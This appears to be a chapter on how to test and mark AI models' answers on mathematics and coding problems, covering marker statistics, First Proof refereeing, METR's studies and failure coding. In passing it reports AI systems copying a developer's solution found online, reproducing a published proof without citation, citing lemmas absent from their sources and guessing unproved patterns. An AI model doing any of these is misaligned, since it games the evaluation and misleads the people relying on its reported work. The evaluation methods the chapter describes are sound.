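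Blind markers can still reach different verdicts if they judge from different positions. Google's LearnLM team compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with other models as tutors in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), hiding the models' names from the judges. Educators playing students rated Gemini and ChatGPT-4o equally good at helping them reach their learning goals, but experts who later read the same conversations rated Gemini clearly higher. One educator wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it," but thought it a bad tutor. A rubric therefore has to specify whose needs the answer should meet.

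Markers also grow stricter, more lenient or tired over a long session. If they mark all of A's answers before starting on B's, these changes affect the two models differently. It is better to mark all the answers to one problem together and to shuffle the order of the models for each problem. Shuffling also evens out the effect of contrast, which makes an average answer look good after a terrible one.

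A second marker, working independently, catches slips and shows which marks depend on who gives them. Comparing their marks doesn't reveal mistakes that both markers make, such as accepting a convincing argument with a subtle gap.

### What wrong marks do to a score

Let a be the share of wrong answers that the marker passes, and b the share of right answers that the marker fails. If the model's true success rate is p, its expected score is

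score = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Suppose the marker passes 20% of wrong answers and fails 5% of right ones. A true rate of 60% then reads as 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 65%. The same marker affects other models differently:

| True success rate | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 30% | 42.5% |
| 60% | 65% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 95% | about 91% |

Weak models gain the most, because they have more wrong answers that the marker can pass by mistake. Marking errors multiply the gap between any two models by 1 − a − b, or 0.75. A true gap of 20 points therefore appears as 15, which is even harder to detect with twenty items.

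In principle, the tester can reverse the formula to recover the true rate as (score − a)/(1 − a − b). But a small test gives very poor estimates of a and b. If an expert rechecks eight wrong answers and finds that the marker passed two of them, the Wilson interval for a runs from 7% to 59%. The tester gains more by finding and correcting the errors.

On a twenty-item test, changing two marks can move a score by ten points, and changing one can decide whether a difference is significant. For example, if one model got six items right that the other got wrong, and the reverse never happened, the difference is significant. It would not be if one of those six answers was really wrong.

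How much a second marker reduces the error depends on how disagreements are settled. Suppose an answer passes only if both markers pass it, and their errors are unrelated. The share of wrong answers that pass falls from 20% to 4%, but the share of right answers that fail rises from 5% to nearly 10%. A model that gets 60% of answers right would then score about 56% on average. The two markers would disagree on about four answers in twenty, few enough to reread and discuss.

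### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of answers to which both markers give the same mark. But two markers who each pass most answers will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement we would expect if the markers' decisions were unrelated.

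Suppose two markers each pass 15 of 20 answers and agree on 18, both passing 14 and both failing 4. If their decisions were unrelated, they would both pass an answer with probability 0.75 × 0.75 and both fail it with probability 0.25 × 0.25, so chance agreement is 0.625. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.625)/0.375, or 0.73.

With only 20 answers, this figure is very uncertain. Its approximate standard error is √(0.90 × 0.10/20)/0.375, or 0.18, which gives a rough 95% interval from 0.4 to 1. The agreement between the markers could be anywhere from moderate to almost perfect.

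Kappa also depends on how many answers pass. If each marker fails one answer, but they fail different ones, they still agree on 18 of 20. Chance agreement is now 0.905, so kappa is −0.05. When nearly all answers pass, a tester should report the counts as well as kappa. Even a high kappa doesn't prove the marks are right, because both markers can misjudge the same answers.

### First Proof before it had referees

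On 5 February 2026 the organisers of First Proof published their first ten research problems and let anyone try them for about a week with any AI system. They didn't grade the results. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that when the organisers tried public models, they got a confidently worded proof of every problem, but only two of the proofs were correct. OpenAI's chief scientist believed six of the company's ten solutions were probably correct, but mathematicians soon pointed to possible gaps in at least one of the six.

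The Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* reports that the AI systems together solved at least six problems. It also says that some solutions were nearly impossible to check, and that it was sometimes hard to tell how much of the work mathematicians had done.

### How thirty referees marked 39 proofs

For the second batch, the organisers ran the systems themselves and arranged the marking like a journal's peer review. The batch had ten unpublished problems, which several models had failed in preliminary tests. Three of the four systems were harnesses, software that calls existing models many times and checks their work. These were ProofCouncil (from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University), the UCLA Moonshot Harness and Princeton's Momus. The fourth system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own. Each system had one attempt at each problem and 24 hours for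 the whole set. Errors in OpenAI's service stopped ProofCouncil from producing anything for problem 6, which left 39 solutions.

Thirty expert referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. The editors replaced the systems' names with random animal names, such as Ocelot, Badger and Marmot. At least two referees reported on each solution. They gave the most weight to correctness and chose one of four grades:

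- **Essentially flawless:** any remaining disagreement is about style.
- **Minor revisions:** there are a few errors that someone could readily correct.
- **Major revisions:** a flaw in carrying out the strategy needs significant work.
- **Reject:** the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

The first two grades count as a pass, so the line between minor and major revisions determines the score. When some referees asked where the boundaries lay, the editors told them to imagine a mathematician in the field repairing the solution's mathematical error or gap. The solution needed only minor revisions if the referee was confident enough in the repair not to need to review it. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be graded below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. The editors then turned the reports into a single verdict on each solution.

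| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Between them, the systems solved seven problems, but none solved problems 4, 8 or 10. The UCLA system and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed the same five problems, so pass marks alone can't rank one above the other. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) nevertheless ranks UCLA second and ChatGPT third.

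Even the gap between six passes and one is not quite statistically significant. ProofCouncil solved five problems that Momus failed and failed none that Momus solved, which gives a p-value of 0.0625. Abouzaid and colleagues think it plausible that ProofCouncil would have solved problem 6 without the technical fault, because ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the model it is based on, solved it. ProofCouncil would then have solved six problems that Momus failed, still with none the other way, and the difference would have been significant.

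### How firm are those marks?

The referees sometimes disagreed. One recommended minor revisions to ProofCouncil's solution to problem 1, while the other called it essentially flawless. The referees debated whether ProofCouncil's solution to problem 8 deserved major revisions or rejection, because it relied on a claim that was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. All three referees recommended major revisions to ChatGPT's solution to problem 10, but one considered it close to rejection.

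None of these disagreements involved one referee passing a solution that another failed, and the editors' summaries record no such case. This is good evidence that the marking was consistent, though the referees were not fully independent. They worked in the same place and could ask one another mathematical questions, but had to make their own judgements. They also knew that every solution came from an AI system, so the animal names could prevent bias towards a particular system but not for or against AI in general.

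Some marks were close calls even when the referees agreed. Problem 3 is to find the probabilities for which an inequality always holds. ProofCouncil's solution settled some values and left others open. All three referees still recommended minor revisions, because its mathematics was correct and partly new. The problem's authors didn't have a complete answer either. A marker who required a complete answer would have reduced ProofCouncil's score to five and the number of problems solved to six.

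Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the scores as ranges, with six or seven for ProofCouncil and four or five for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. It also notes that the referees spent two days on a process that usually takes half a year or more. They could have missed a subtle error, especially in a proof like UCLA's for problem 6, which passed although one referee found it hard to check line by line.

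The referees found missing or incorrect citations in more than half of the solutions, including many that passed. All three passing solutions to problem 2 followed a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem. ProofCouncil's solution adapted his proof line by line in places, down to the labels, without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a journal would probably have rejected such a paper at once. The solution still passed under First Proof's rules, so a score of six out of ten measures mathematical correctness, not whether the work was fit to publish.

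The referees rejected proofs that depended on a bad citation. In problem 3, the UCLA system and ChatGPT both relied on two key lemmas that don't appear in the sources they cited. The referees constructed a counterexample to one of UCLA's lemmas. A marker who didn't check the references could have passed both solutions.

### The third batch and progress since June

First Proof changed its marking for the third batch to give separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution, again from about 30 referees working double blind (*Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026). The correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* explains that solutions scoring at least 0.5 counted as correct.

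Deducting points for wrong answers discourages guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and no answer scores 0, then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Siege, Anthropic's system, submitted nothing for five problems and got three of the other five right, so its success rate is 30% of all the problems or 60% of those it answered.

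ProofCouncil solved nine problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and a system called MerLean solved four. Humanize, which runs on an open-weight model, solved none. Every problem had at least one correct solution. The separate marks also show flaws that a single grade can hide. The referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

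First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the second batch. This implies that ProofCouncil solved seven in June, one more than in the editors' published decisions, perhaps because the new count includes problem 6.

AI mathematics has advanced a great deal since June 2026, and the evidence goes well beyond First Proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes 372 results on open problems from across mathematics, which OpenAI released on 6 October. Of these, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 372 proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

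Lean removes the need to mark proofs by hand. Adamczewski (2026) uses it in *FrontierMath Erdős*, where a model must prove or disprove each of 68 conjectures, and writes that "an accepted proof is a proof". A person still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original question. The method also works only for questions that can be stated formally, which rules out most requests for advice or explanation.

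### Olympiad proofs

Competition problems are easier to mark than research problems because they have known solutions and an established points system. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested several reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the problems' release, and expert human markers scored the answers. No model scored above 30%, and most scored below 5%.

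Leading models had already matched or beaten top human contestants on the AIME, which accepts only a final number. The olympiad's harder problems explain part of the contrast. But marking only final answers also gives full credit for a lucky guess or a pattern the model never proved, and the olympiad's markers did not give full credit for either.

Scores soon rose. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* reports that AI systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, earning 35 of 42 points (83%). The competition's president said its graders found Google's solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. LLM Stats' *USAMO 2026* lists a score of 36 out of 42 for the model MiniMax M3 on the 2026 USA olympiad.

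For the 2026 proofs, two language models replaced the earlier markers. They used rubrics written by human experts, and the lower of the two marks counted. Taking the lower mark guards against generous marking but may underrate some good proofs. Marking error could matter for a difference of a few points, but it can't plausibly explain a rise from below 30% to 86%.

### Models as second markers

A tester without an expert colleague may want to use a language model as the second marker. The closest evidence for research-level proofs comes from the Ramanujan Challenge, a set of ten number theory problems that drew 228 submissions in July and August 2026. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) compares the verdicts of human experts, who graded the proofs as correct, partial or having major issues, with those of Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna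 on 137 proofs.

The models agreed with the experts on 66.2% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.50. Always giving the experts' most common verdict would have produced 39.4% agreement. In 7.1% of all verdicts, a model called a proof correct when the experts had not. Since no verdict covered more than 39.4% of the proofs, at least 60.6% were not fully correct, and the models passed at most about 12% of these. That is better than the careless marker in the worked example, but agreement on only two verdicts in three is too low for a model to mark alone.

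Sorani and colleagues also gave the models summaries of each submission with a list of possible problems. The share of verdicts in which the models wrongly accepted a proof fell to 4.9%, but they also rejected more correct proofs, and overall agreement fell to 63.3%. However, none of the three models was among the strongest available, and the human experts had themselves consulted AI summaries and OpenAI's Codex, so their verdicts were not entirely independent of AI.

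Models do better on ordinary exams with detailed rubrics. AlGhamdi had Claude Opus 4.6 mark a handwritten computer graphics exam and compared its marks on 20 papers with the instructor's. The correlation was 0.97, and the marks differed by 0.85 out of 20 on average. Claude was slightly generous, by 0.68 marks, and sometimes gave credit for answers that had the right keywords but didn't show understanding. When it marked 15 papers again a week later, the results were nearly the same. This doesn't prove that the marks were accurate, because a model can repeat the same mistake. The comparison also had only one human marker, so it can't show whether Claude differed from the instructor more than a second instructor would have.

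Instructions can considerably change the marks a model gives. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) gave six model configurations strict and then lenient instructions for marking 28 students' answers to a discrete mathematics exam. The lenient instructions brought every model's marks closer to the human ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average error in a student's total fell from 12.7 points to 8.0. But the correlation between its totals and the human totals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34, so it became worse at telling strong students from weak ones. For someone comparing two chat models, it matters more that the marks rank them correctly than that the marks are right on average.

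Models are improving quickly at finding errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many known errors models could detect in policy evaluation papers. The first reasoning models had found about 30% of them eighteen months earlier. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July one model found 99%. These figures measure only how often a model notices a real error, and a marker must also avoid objecting to sound work. Errors in economics papers may also be easier to find than a gap in a new proof.

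Given this record, a model is more useful for choosing which answers a person should reread than for deciding the marks. At the disagreement rate Sorani and colleagues found, a marking model would differ from the human marker on about 14 of the forty answers in a twenty-problem comparison of two chat models. The person should record a mark before reading the model's comments, so that the comments don't influence it.

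The tester also has to check that the second marker actually marked the answer. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes an automated proof search in which three models reviewed each attempt. In one case, Gemini and GPT rejected a proof for mathematical reasons, but the request to Claude failed with a technical error. The software recorded the error as a rejection, so the verdict looked unanimous.

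## What does reading the answers show that the score does not?

Two models that each get 14 of 20 problems right may fail the other six for different reasons. One may misread questions, while the other understands them but makes algebra mistakes. To find out, the tester has to read the wrong answers and find the error in each.

### From notes to failure types

The tester first reads every answer, including the correct ones, and writes a short note on each fault without using a ready-made list. The tester then groups similar notes into failure types, and names and defines each type. Once the list is final, the tester rereads all the answers and counts how many show each type. The second reading is necessary because a fault that seemed trivial in the second answer may turn out, by the fifteenth, to be part of a pattern.

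Social scientists have long studied interviews and documents this way. They call the labels "codes" and the first stage "open coding", because the labels come from the text rather than an existing list. Open coding is part of grounded theory, in which researchers build hypotheses from their material instead of starting with one to test. They usually keep reading until they find no new categories, a point they call "saturation".

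Researchers now use the same method on AI failures. For *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), two people independently labelled a random fifth of 705 problems reported by users of open-source language models. The researchers grouped the labels into a list, tried it on reports they had not used to draft it, and wrote a guide with definitions and borderline examples. The guide covered 60 types of problem, which is far too many for a test of twenty answers.

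Davis did not sort the errors into types, but the published comments are detailed enough for us to try it. The three ChatGPT variants gave 17 answers that were wrong or partly wrong, leaving aside o3's misreading of problem 17. Here is one way to group them, with each answer under a single type:

| Failure type | Answers | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or unsound argument | 6 | 15, 19 |
| Overlooked case or condition | 5 | 8, 10, 18 |
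| Misread question or unwarranted assumption | 4 | 3, 9 |
| Wrong calculation | 2 | 11, 13 |

The six missing or unsound arguments make that fault look the most common, but all six come from two problems that every variant failed. Some of the classifications are also debatable. In problem 9, one variant assumed that the centre of a region was at the origin, which another reader might call an overlooked case. Borderline cases like this cause much of the disagreement between readers. In pilot work for *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), agreement began at a kappa of only 0.3 to 0.4, largely for this reason.

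It also helps to choose failure types that a reader can check. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) notes that failures with concrete evidence, such as a program that contradicts the agent's own report, are easier to judge than failures of self-awareness. So "cites a paper that does not exist" is a better type than "shallow understanding".

### METR's eighteen software tasks

In August 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*. It describes a test on 18 real programming tasks from two open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis, a testing tool for Python. Human developers had taken from 20 minutes to four hours on each task, and 1.3 hours on average.

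METR gave the tasks to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with basic tools for editing files and running code. It then checked the agent's work with tests the agent never saw, which the human developers had written for the same tasks. On average, 38% of attempts passed, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 19 points.

METR's researchers also picked one attempt at random for each task and read 15 of them, having no time for the other three. They judged whether the project could merge each submission, or add it to its code, without substantial further work. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but none was fit to merge as it stood. METR's percentages for five failure types correspond to these counts:

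| Failure type | Among 11 that failed the tests | Among 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Too few tests of its own | 10 | 4 |
| Inadequate documentation | 8 of 9 | 3 |
| Formatting or typing errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other problems of code quality | 7 | 2 |

Two tasks needed no documentation. Every submission had at least three of the five faults, and three submissions had all five.

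The developers' tests only checked whether the code worked. One submission, a function for cutting up text that may contain emoji, worked as well as the human version. But it lacked adequate tests and documentation, had formatting errors, and was longer than necessary because it didn't use a function the library already had. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix it. The average estimate was 42 minutes for all 15 submissions and 26 minutes for the four that passed the tests, though METR calls these figures very rough.

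Reading the attempts also showed that some should not count. Both projects are public, and in several attempts the agent had found the human developer's solution online. METR excluded these, checked every other attempt at the same tasks and found a few more. Someone who looked only at the test results could have counted the copied solutions as successes.

With none out of 15, the true rate could still have been as high as about 18%. METR read only four submissions that passed the tests, so the rate for those could have been as high as 53%. METR's original chart gave the result an interval from 0% to 0%, an error that METR acknowledged when it replaced the chart on 13 August.

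METR added several caveats. Both projects are large and mature, with stricter standards than most software. All the tasks came with thorough tests, so they may have been more clearly defined than ordinary work. The agent was simple, and project-specific instructions might have closed part of the gap. Another weakness is that the reviewers did not score any human submissions by the same rules, so we cannot tell how many they would have rejected.

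### What the larger study confirmed

A commenter in *METR research update*, a LessWrong discussion, advised against taking the absolute numbers too seriously and expressed interest in a replication. In March 2026, METR published a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into three well-known Python projects, reviewed 296 AI submissions from five models, covering 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark.

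The maintainers also reviewed 47 human submissions that the projects had already accepted, without being told which submissions were by humans and which were by models. They approved only 68% of the human ones. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so that a model whose work the maintainers approved as often as the human work would score 100%.

After this adjustment, the models' success rates were on average 24 points lower than their scores on the benchmark's automatic tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the human submissions for comparison, the measured gap would have been 35 points. Roughly half of the AI submissions that passed the automatic tests were not good enough to merge, even after the adjustment.

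The larger study therefore supports the small study's main finding that test results overstate how much of an agent's work a project can use as is. But before the adjustment, maintainers in the larger study approved between a third and a half of the submissions that passed the tests. At those rates, reviewers would reject all of four randomly chosen passing submissions between 6% and 20% of the time, so METR's earlier result could easily have been partly bad luck.

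The tasks also differed in size. The human solutions changed about 17 lines of code on average in the larger study, compared with more than 500 in the small one. METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, the most common fault in 2025, found in 14 of the 15 submissions. Both differences probably raised the approval rate.

The maintainers rejected some submissions for poor style and others because they did not solve the problem or broke other code, even though they had passed the tests. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. In METR's study, the maintainers looked at submissions that had failed the tests for 27 tasks and found a valid submission for only one task.

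The agents in both studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. A benchmark now tests what the maintainers were asked, whether a project would merge a model's code. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers built it, spending over 40 hours on each task.

### Three of Davis's problems

All three ChatGPT variants failed problem 3, which concerns a satellite that circles the Earth over both poles. Travelling south, it passes directly above a place at 40° north. The question is when it will next cross the plane that contains the circle of latitude 40° north.

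This plane cuts through the Earth parallel to the equator, about 4,100 kilometres north of it. The satellite is so high that it is still far north of the plane when it is directly above 40° north. It reaches the plane 79 minutes later, above about 8° north.

Davis asked the question in two versions, and all three variants got the same mark on both, although their mistake on the second was the opposite of their mistake on the first. With the original wording, which left out the Earth's radius and the satellite's height, they treated both positions as "directly above 40° north". With the revised wording, which supplied those figures, they treated both positions as lying in the plane.

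This suggests that the variants did not have a fixed misconception about satellites. A solver who assumes both positions are directly above 40° north does not need the radius or the height, so giving these numbers may have made the other reading seem more likely.

One case cannot settle this. Two of the three variants are the same model with and without web search, so they are not independent. Even if they were, all three switching would give a p-value of 0.10 on Fisher's exact test. The extra sentence also drew attention to the satellite's height as well as supplying numbers. And a single problem cannot show how often models interpret a question this way.

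Part of problem 10 asks for every number x whose product with its ceiling (the smallest integer not less than x) is between 32 and 50. Both o3 and o4-mini-high with search gave only the positive solutions, without explaining why, although the question included a negative number as an example. o4-mini-high without search found the negative solutions too. Repeated runs would show whether the difference was due to chance, as Davis suspected, or to searching.

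Checking these answers also exposes mistakes in the answer key. Davis's printed solution excludes −6 from the set, although −6 is its own ceiling and −6 × −6 = 36. In the problem's other two parts, the key omits 0 from one answer and includes numbers such as √24, which do not satisfy the equation, in the other.

In Problem 15, the solver must decide whether a function with certain properties always exists. Proving that it does requires showing that an infinite list of numbers can be rearranged in increasing order. This is possible here because the numbers grow without limit, so only finitely many lie below any given value, but it is not possible for every infinite list.

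All three variants proved the more obvious part, but none completed this step at the first attempt. Without search, o4-mini-high stated the required claim but supported it with obviously false ones, and with search it mentioned the issue only vaguely. o3 left the step unproved but gave a correct proof when Davis asked for one.

o3 was able to prove the step, but we can't conclude that it would have solved the whole problem unaided, because Davis's follow-up question pointed to the gap. Davis reports no follow-up for the other two variants, which might have succeeded with the same help.

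### Reading the reasoning

Many models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Companies often show users only a summary of it. For Epoch AI's *Beyond benchmark scores*, fourteen mathematicians read 29 full traces that OpenAI's o3-mini-high produced on FrontierMath problems. Thirteen of the traces led to a correct answer.

Not all of the thirteen correct answers came with a proper solution. FrontierMath requires only a final answer, so a model can sometimes guess a pattern and use it without proving it. Epoch AI calls this "cheesing" and found it in a substantial minority of the correct answers. On the other hand, about 18% of the wrong answers were nearly right. In one, the model only needed to add up its results.

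Around 75% of the 29 traces, or about 22, contained hallucinations, often misremembered terms or formulas. Only 16 traces ended in a wrong answer, so at least six traces with hallucinations must have ended in a correct one. Because a mistake in the working does not always make the final answer wrong, a reader who stops at the first mistake may misidentify the cause of a failure.

The 75% is also uncertain. The Wilson interval for 22 of 29 runs from 58% to 88%, which assumes a random sample. OpenAI ran the test and supplied the traces, and Epoch AI did not have access to all of them. Epoch AI also notes that a trace may not faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer, but did not investigate this.

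### Which failures will twenty answers reveal?

If a type of failure occurs in a proportion p of a model's answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in twenty independent answers is 1 − (1 − p)^20. A tester may need to see it twice before recognising it as a type, and seeing it twice is much less likely when p is small.

| How often the failure occurs | Expected cases in 20 answers | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least two |
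|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 18% | 2% |
| 5% | 1 | 64% | 26% |
| 10% | 2 | 88% | 61% |
| 14% | 2.8 | 95% | 79% |

A tester who reads twenty answers sees most of the common failures but misses most of the rare ones. The tester needs to read 59 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 5% of answers.

In *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians marked models' solutions to research-level problems without knowing which model had written them. They recorded errors under fixed headings, such as faulty logic, hallucination and miscalculation, and found fundamental misunderstandings in 10% of the solutions. A tester who read twenty such solutions would probably see at least one misunderstanding of this kind, but could not estimate how common they are with much precision. If two of the twenty solutions contained one, the Wilson interval for the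 true rate would run from 3% to 30%.

Many failures also occur only on certain kinds of problems. Suppose a model omits negative solutions half the time. If only one problem in the set has a negative solution, the tester has a 50% chance of missing the fault, and if none does, reading the answers will not reveal it.

Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised a rough way to estimate the chance that the next wrong answer will show a new type of error. If each wrong answer belongs to one type, that chance is about the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of wrong answers. In Davis's results, o4-mini-high without search gave seven wrong answers, and in our grouping only one type, wrong calculation, appeared exactly once. The estimate is therefore 1/7, or about 14%, though seven answers are too few for much confidence in it.

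### From a mistake to its cause

One verified success supports the claim that a model can solve a problem at least some of the time. A single failure shows that the model sometimes makes that mistake under the conditions tested, but not that it is unable to solve the problem. The wording may have been ambiguous, as in Davis's problem 17, a setting such as reasoning effort may have been too low, or the model might succeed on the next run.

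Why the model made the mistake is a separate question. In problem 19, two regions lie side by side, and one straight line cuts each in half. A second line has less than half of the left region below it and more than half of the right region. The task is to find where the two lines can cross.

The two lines must cross somewhere between the outer edges of the two regions. If they crossed further out, tilting one line to match the other would either increase the area below it in both regions or reduce that area in both. All three variants answered that the lines could cross anywhere. Davis found this the most striking failure because the correct answer is easy to see in a picture.

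The models may have been unable to picture the diagram, or they may not have checked what happens when the lines cross far to one side. To find out which, the tester can supply a diagram in one version of the question and, in another, ask directly whether the lines could cross far to the right. If only the diagram helps, the first explanation becomes more likely.

Each version needs several runs, in new conversations and with the same settings. If the model fails every time with the old wording and succeeds every time with the new one, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.10 with three runs of each version, 0.029 with four, and 0.008 with five. Even a significant result applies only to that problem, and the tester would need other problems with the same feature to show that the explanation holds more widely.

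### Do readers find what they expect?

Critics of close reading object that people notice the patterns they already believe in. At least one of Davis's variants failed nine problems: six of the ten that involve geometry and three of the other ten. Someone who thinks chat models are bad at geometry could point out that six of the nine involve it. If geometry made no difference, though, a gap at least this large between the two groups, in either direction, would occur about 37% of the time.

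Reading the answers can also show that an expected fault is not the main one. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) examines eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of which reached a correct final answer. The study looked for bad citations, among other faults, but an automatic check confirmed 16 of the 22 citations, and five of the six doubtful ones came from a single problem. The paper concludes that citations were not the problem. That conclusion may be too strong, because First Proof's referees found that a real paper does not always contain the result a model attributes to it.

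Fixed definitions make it harder to stretch a category to fit a favourite theory, but a closed list can lead readers to force a new kind of mistake into an old category. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) started with a list based on a pilot sample and let annotators propose changes as they worked, which the others then reviewed. A tester who adds a category this way should reread the earlier answers for it.

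A second reader can show whether the first reader's faults are apparent to others. For *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, a second person who had not seen the earlier labels labelled 150 failures and 50 steps in which nothing had failed. Including sound work helps to identify a reader who finds fault with everything. METR's human submissions served the same purpose.

The second reader must also be independent. For *Failure as a Process* (2026), two people checked the labels on 1,184 failed attempts by coding agents, with kappas between 0.78 and 0.94. But Claude Opus 4.6 had drafted the labels, so some of this agreement may come from the draft.

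Two independent readers can share the same expectations, so new cases are a stronger check. A tester who suspects that a model leaves out negative solutions can write ten new problems that have them. If the model leaves them out half the time, and its results on the ten problems are independent, it has a 99.9% chance of doing so at least once. Ten complete answers would therefore be strong evidence that the tester was wrong.

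## How should a small comparison be planned, reported and extended?

Testers may be more likely to publish a small test when it shows a large gap between two models than when it shows none. The published results can therefore mislead readers even if every tester marks fairly.

### The failures nobody reports

Terence Tao (2026), a mathematician at UCLA, described this bias in a 17 January post about AI attempts on open mathematical problems. People whose tool makes no progress on a problem have little incentive to say so, and failures that are reported are less likely to go viral than successes.

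Tao recommended a database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven record both successes and failures. Their site, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, covers questions from the forum MathOverflow and problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Most of the attempts are by GPT-5.2 Pro. Tao put the success rate on the Erdős problems at one or two percent, with the successes overwhelmingly among the easier ones. With over 600 problems still open, that rate would yield about 6 to 12 solutions, enough for regular reports of success. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported one of these successes alongside the low overall rate.

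In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Terence Tao*, Tao said that AI had helped to solve about fifty Erdős problems, almost all of which had attracted practically no earlier work. Systematic sweeps succeeded on only 1% or 2% of problems, but people could run them on a large scale and "pick the winners".

Unreported failures also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each solve 1.5% of the problems they try. If people test one on 600 problems and the other on 100, the first will solve about nine and the second will solve one or two. Anyone who sees only the solutions will think the first model is much better.

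The January figure is now out of date. In May 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues) reported how an AI agent that writes computer-checked proofs did on Erdős problems and on conjectures from the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences. Adamczewski later gave five models the same 68 Erdős problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom had chosen for their interest and difficulty. Only the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, solved any.

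Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's 372 October results came from about 4,000 open problems. OpenAI presented 63% of the results as full solutions, which is about 6% of the problems tried.

| Test | Problems tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsoukalas and colleagues, Erdős problems | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues, OEIS conjectures | 492 | 44 | 8.9% |
| Adamczewski, GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |
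| OpenAI, October 2026, full solutions | about 4,000 | about 234 | about 6% |

These percentages don't form a trend, because they come from different sets of problems. Adamczewski's set leaves out the easy problems that supplied most of the early successes, so 2.9% of it is a greater achievement than 2% of the whole list would have been in January. Adamczewski also notes that the nine statements belong to only seven Erdős problems, of which the agent unambiguously resolved four.

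Progress on famous problems has been faster than the January figure suggested. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes dozens of open problems that AI solved in the last few months, alone or with people, including the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November.

Reporting has improved too. In August, OpenAI announced ten mathematical results, each costing less than $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. For the October release, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised statistics on the number of problems attempted.

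Researchers can also report every outcome from the start. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes a team that tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight.

### How to get a winner from two equal models

Selective reporting can produce a false winner in small tests of chat models even when everyone is honest. Suppose A and B are equally good, and on any item there is a 15% chance that only A is right and a 15% chance that only B is right. On twenty items, A will lead by four or more items 7.5% of the time. If twenty people each run such a test, there is a 79% chance that at least one of them sees A lead by that much. If only those people post their results, readers will see strong support for A.

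One person can do the same by rewording the prompts. If the tester tries five wordings and their results are independent, there is a 32% chance that A will lead by at least four problems on at least one wording. The tester may sincerely believe that the wording that gave A this lead was the clearest.

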